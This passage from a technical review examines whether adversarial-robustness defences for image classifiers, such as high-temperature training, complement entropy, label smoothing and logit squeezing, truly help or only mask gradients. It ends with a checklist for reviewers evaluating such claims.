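Xuan and colleagues also tried a temperature in adversarial training. Writing z(x) for the logits of image x, they minimised

L(z(x)/τ, y) + L(z(x + δ), y)

so the temperature applies only to the clean image. Between τ = 1 and τ = 100, the ResNet-50's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.67% to 84.27%, while its accuracy under PGD rose from 42.63% to 48.53%. The rise wasn't steady. At τ = 10, both figures were lower than at τ = 1.

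Saturation is less likely here, because the attacked image keeps its ordinary temperature and training heavily penalises a confident wrong answer on it. The temperature may only have changed the balance between the two terms. At τ = 100, the derivative of the clean term with respect to any logit is at most 0.01, so training depends almost entirely on attacked images, as in standard adversarial training. Hou and colleagues' standard model, a smaller ResNet-18, had an accuracy of 84.35% on clean images and 46.70% under 20-step PGD, which is close to the result at τ = 100. Showing that the temperature adds anything would require a comparison with a ResNet-50 trained on attacked images alone, and an attack stronger than PGD.

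### Complement entropy and its guided version

Complement entropy is the entropy H of the wrong-class shares, averaged over a batch, so raising it directly evens out the shares. *Complement Objective Training* alternates between an update that lowers cross-entropy and one that raises H/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. Training takes about 1.6 times as long as usual.

The method reduced the error rates of five CIFAR-10 networks under the fast gradient sign method by 4 to 10 percentage points. On a ResNet-110, the rate fell from 62.23% to 52.72%. But the attack on the ordinary networks used the gradient of cross-entropy, while the attack on the networks trained with the new method used the sum of that gradient and the gradient of the entropy objective. The paper suggests that the second gradient may "push away" the first, which may partly explain the improvement. If so, the attacker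 could do better by leaving the second gradient out.

The paper also tested the new networks on adversarial examples made for the ordinary ones. When these examples were made with ten gradient steps instead of one, the new networks' error rates were only 0.8 to 3.6 points lower than those of the ordinary networks. Transferred examples are usually less effective than examples made for the network under attack, so even this small difference may be partly due to the testing method.

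Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, replaced cross-entropy altogether. For one image, their loss is

L = −p_y^(1/3) × H / log(K − 1)

(They print it with the opposite sign, but their description of the loss requires this one.) Dividing by log(K − 1) puts the entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the guiding factor p_y^(1/3), a classifier could minimise the loss by making the wrong classes equally probable while giving the true class almost no probability. In the toy photograph of a dog, where p_y is 0.867 and the shares are 0.88 and 0.12, the loss is −0.50. Raising p_y to 1 with the same shares would lower it only to −0.53, while making the shares equal with the same p_y would lower it to −0.95. Once a classifier is fairly confident, the loss therefore mostly rewards evenness.

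The same paper gives complement entropy a harder test than the original paper did. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.04 (about 10/255).

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Complement entropy | Guided version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 14.76% | 33.62% | 41.22% |
| Ten gradient steps | 0.25% | 7.49% | 19.59% |
| Forty steps with momentum | 0% | 0% | 15.44% |
| PGD, forty steps | 0% | not reported | 5.91% |
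| C&W | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

Complement entropy more than doubled accuracy against a one-step attack but gave no protection against a forty-step attack with momentum. The guided version kept 5.91% accuracy under PGD. That figure probably indicates how much evening out the wrong-class probabilities can help better than the 94% from high-temperature training does, because the guided loss doesn't enlarge the logits as high-temperature training does.

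Some of the guided version's gain may also come from attacks that got stuck. As ε rose from 0.04 to 0.2, accuracy under the momentum attack fell only from 15.44% to 12.69%. At ε = 0.2, an attacker can change every pixel value by a fifth of its range, which should be enough to fool the network on almost any image. When Chen and colleagues combined their loss with adversarial training, accuracy under PGD barely rose, from 41.50% to 41.57%.

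### Label smoothing

Label smoothing trains the model in the ordinary way, but on more even labels. With K classes and a smoothing factor η, the label for the true class is 1 − η + η/K instead of 1, and the label for each wrong class is η/K instead of 0. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported that label smoothing generally improved robustness against four kinds of attack, including DeepFool and C&W.

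Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, used a very high smoothing factor, 0.9. With ten classes, this makes the labels 0.19 for the true class and 0.09 for each of the others. A network that reproduced these labels exactly would have even wrong-class shares and a logit gap of log(0.19/0.09), or 0.75. The trained network's logits ranged from about −0.08 to 0.7. Gaps this small rule out saturation on clean images, so the experiment comes much closer to isolating the effect of even shares. The table compares this network with an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

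| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, margin loss, 20 steps | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| MultiTargeted, 18 starts | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy, 100 steps | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| Margin loss from 20 diversified starts | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD examples from an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

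Under plain PGD, label smoothing appears to beat adversarial training by more than 23 points, but it provides almost no robustness. Even adversarial examples made for a different network fool the label-smoothed network on most images.

Judging by the table, indecision between classes probably accounts for some of the failure, but step size seems to matter more. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss, which follows only the runner-up, made almost no difference, perhaps because the runner-up can change at every step when the classes are nearly tied. MultiTargeted, which keeps one target for a whole run, did much better, but it also had 18 starts. Auto-PGD did better still with the ordinary cross-entropy mixture and larger steps. Plain PGD was also more effective with ten steps of ε/5, which left 64.01% accuracy, than with 20 steps of ε/10.

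Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem using a single input value. The true-class logit can reach a low point near the image before any other class overtakes it, and an attack that takes small steps gets stuck there. They acknowledge that they don't know why label smoothing produces such traps.

Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced the label-smoothed network's accuracy to 6.86%, but left Yang's ResNet-50, trained at a high temperature (τ = 100), at 84.63%. The architectures differ, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, if evenly spread wrong-class probabilities were the main obstacle in both networks, the same attack should have overcome it in both.

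Later tests have not shown label smoothing to be a reliable defence. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found that adding it to adversarial training can cause gradient masking, in which a defence deprives attacks of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. The paper reveals the masking by guiding the attack with a second network that doesn't have it.

*Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) tested negative smoothing factors as well as positive ones, as part of a study of privacy. In almost every case, untargeted attacks succeeded far less often against networks trained with negative smoothing than against those trained with ordinary or positively smoothed labels. Fu and colleagues' form of the training loss helps to explain this. Writing M_k for z_y − z_k, it is

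log(1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(−M_k)) + (η/K) Σ_{k≠y} M_k

A positive η penalises large gaps between logits, which keeps the logits small, while a negative η rewards larger gaps without limit. If small, even logits protected a network, positive smoothing should have worked at least as well as negative smoothing. The success of negative smoothing looks more like an effect of saturation, and dividing the logits before the attack would test this.

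### Logit squeezing and added noise

Logit squeezing penalises large logits directly. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) introduced it as a penalty on the norm of the logits, so training minimises

L + β‖z‖

where β sets the strength of the penalty. When all the logits are close to zero, the wrong classes can't differ much in probability.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained networks with logit squeezing and tested them against increasingly strong attacks. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 16/255, ten PGD steps reduced accuracy to 27.0%. With 400 steps of twice the size it fell to 7.0%, and with 100 random starts to 1.7%. On MNIST the same approach reduced accuracy from 70.6% to 5.0%, though this took 10,000 starts. An adversarially trained MNIST network fell only from 95.2% to 88.0%. The loss around images in the squeezed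 networks had many local maxima where PGD could get stuck.

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) argued in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* that both methods work if training also adds random Gaussian noise to the images. Without noise, their MNIST networks had 0% accuracy under PGD with either method. With noise and strong squeezing, a CIFAR-10 network reached 92.68% accuracy on clean images and 52.55% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.25% and 45.84% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model.

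Running the attack for more steps removed that lead. A similar network's accuracy under attack fell from 52.30% to 49.86% with nine random restarts, and to 40.94% with 1,000 steps. Shafahi and colleagues call these drops slight but acknowledge that the network is less robust to such attacks than the adversarially trained one.

Their paper also offers a way to check whether a change in the logits has moved the class boundary. The check divides the logit gap z_y − z_k by the size of the gradient difference ∇z_y − ∇z_k, the same ratio as DeepFool's distance under a per-pixel limit. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so a wider logit gap doesn't make the network more robust if the logits become proportionally more sensitive to the pixels. On MNIST, label smoothing alone reduced the gradient difference, but it reduced the logit gap by as much or slightly more, so the network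 was no more robust. Adding noise shrank the gradient difference much further.

The ratio is a useful check on claims about large or small logits, but it uses the gradient only at the image. A network that is flat near the image and steep a little further out would still get a good score.

### The case for a real gain

High-temperature training does appear to have benefits that can't be the result of failed attacks. Xuan and colleagues tested their networks on images with blur, noise, fog and other ordinary damage. The ResNet-50's average accuracy on these images rose from 72.53% at τ = 1 to 74.93% at τ = 30 on CIFAR-10, and from 46.47% at τ = 1 to 50.67% at τ = 10 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on undamaged images also improved by about one to four points. The transformer didn't benefit in the same way.

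The most favourable evidence for adversarial robustness comes from text. Raina and colleagues trained a language model on film reviews at a temperature of 200, then corrected its confidence by rescaling it with the temperature that minimised cross-entropy on a separate set of labelled reviews. They attacked the rescaled model and tried the resulting examples on the original. This procedure is a good test of masking, since it removed practically all of the apparent robustness gain of their deliberately overconfident model under word-replacement attacks.

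The model trained at high temperature kept an advantage after the same correction. Its accuracy under word replacement was 31.49%, compared with 21.36% for a model trained the same way at the usual temperature. Under a character-level attack, it was 35.18% compared with 21.11%. Clean accuracy fell by one point. Adding the high temperature to most forms of adversarial training produced similar gains.

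This is decent evidence that training at high temperature can do more than hide gradients. It isn't evidence for even shares among the wrong classes, because a two-class classifier has only one. Raina and colleagues suggest instead that the training pushes the logits apart and makes the predicted class harder to change. By Shafahi and colleagues' ratio, that helps only if the gap between the logits grows by a larger factor than their sensitivity to the input. Stronger text attacks might reduce the gain.

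On images, any gain in robustness seems to be small. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that logit squeezing can slightly improve robustness against attacks that don't use gradients, although it seems mainly to mask gradients. In Yang's tests, accuracy under Square Attack rose from 0.45% at τ = 1 to 2.95% at τ = 100 and 6.17% at τ = 150. A better attack could lower each of these figures, so they put an upper limit on the gain but don't show that there is one.

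### A checklist for reviewers

1. Run every attack on the same network trained without the defence. With a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy should fall to about zero. If it doesn't, the attack needs fixing before its results can support any claim.

2. Ask for the logit gaps and wrong-class shares on test images, computed from the raw logits at the temperature the finished classifier uses. Distances between features and prototypes are no substitute, particularly after rescaling.

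3. Repeat PGD with the logits divided by the training temperature, and again with them multiplied by 10 or more. If the defence has no explicit temperature, fit one to a validation set as Raina and colleagues did.

4. Increase the number of steps and random starts, and try several step sizes. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats a large drop under a stronger attack as a sign of masking. When *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) doubled the Auto-PGD steps in AutoAttack and added restarts, most of the defences it tested lost little accuracy, but one lost about nine points.

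5. Attack each likely wrong class separately, keep the target fixed throughout a run, and count any wrong answer as a success. A defence that works only when the attacker doesn't choose a target has not made the classifier robust.

6. Include Square Attack and examples made for an ordinary network. An attacker with full access to the gradients should do at least as well as one without it, so if these attacks do better, the gradient attack is failing.

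7. Raise ε until accuracy reaches zero, as *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) does. An accuracy that levels off suggests masking, but reaching zero doesn't rule it out. Shafahi and colleagues' squeezed network fell to 0% under an unlimited attack and its loss surface looked smooth, yet running 1,000 steps at the normal limit still cost it 11 points.

8. Test the ingredients separately. If the method also adds noise, uses adversarial training or changes the weight on clean images, compare it with a network that has those features but makes no attempt to even out the wrong classes.

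9. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack, and compare that figure with the same one for an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. For the ResNet-50 trained at τ = 100, this gives a robust accuracy of at most 2.95%, instead of the 94.29% measured with PGD.
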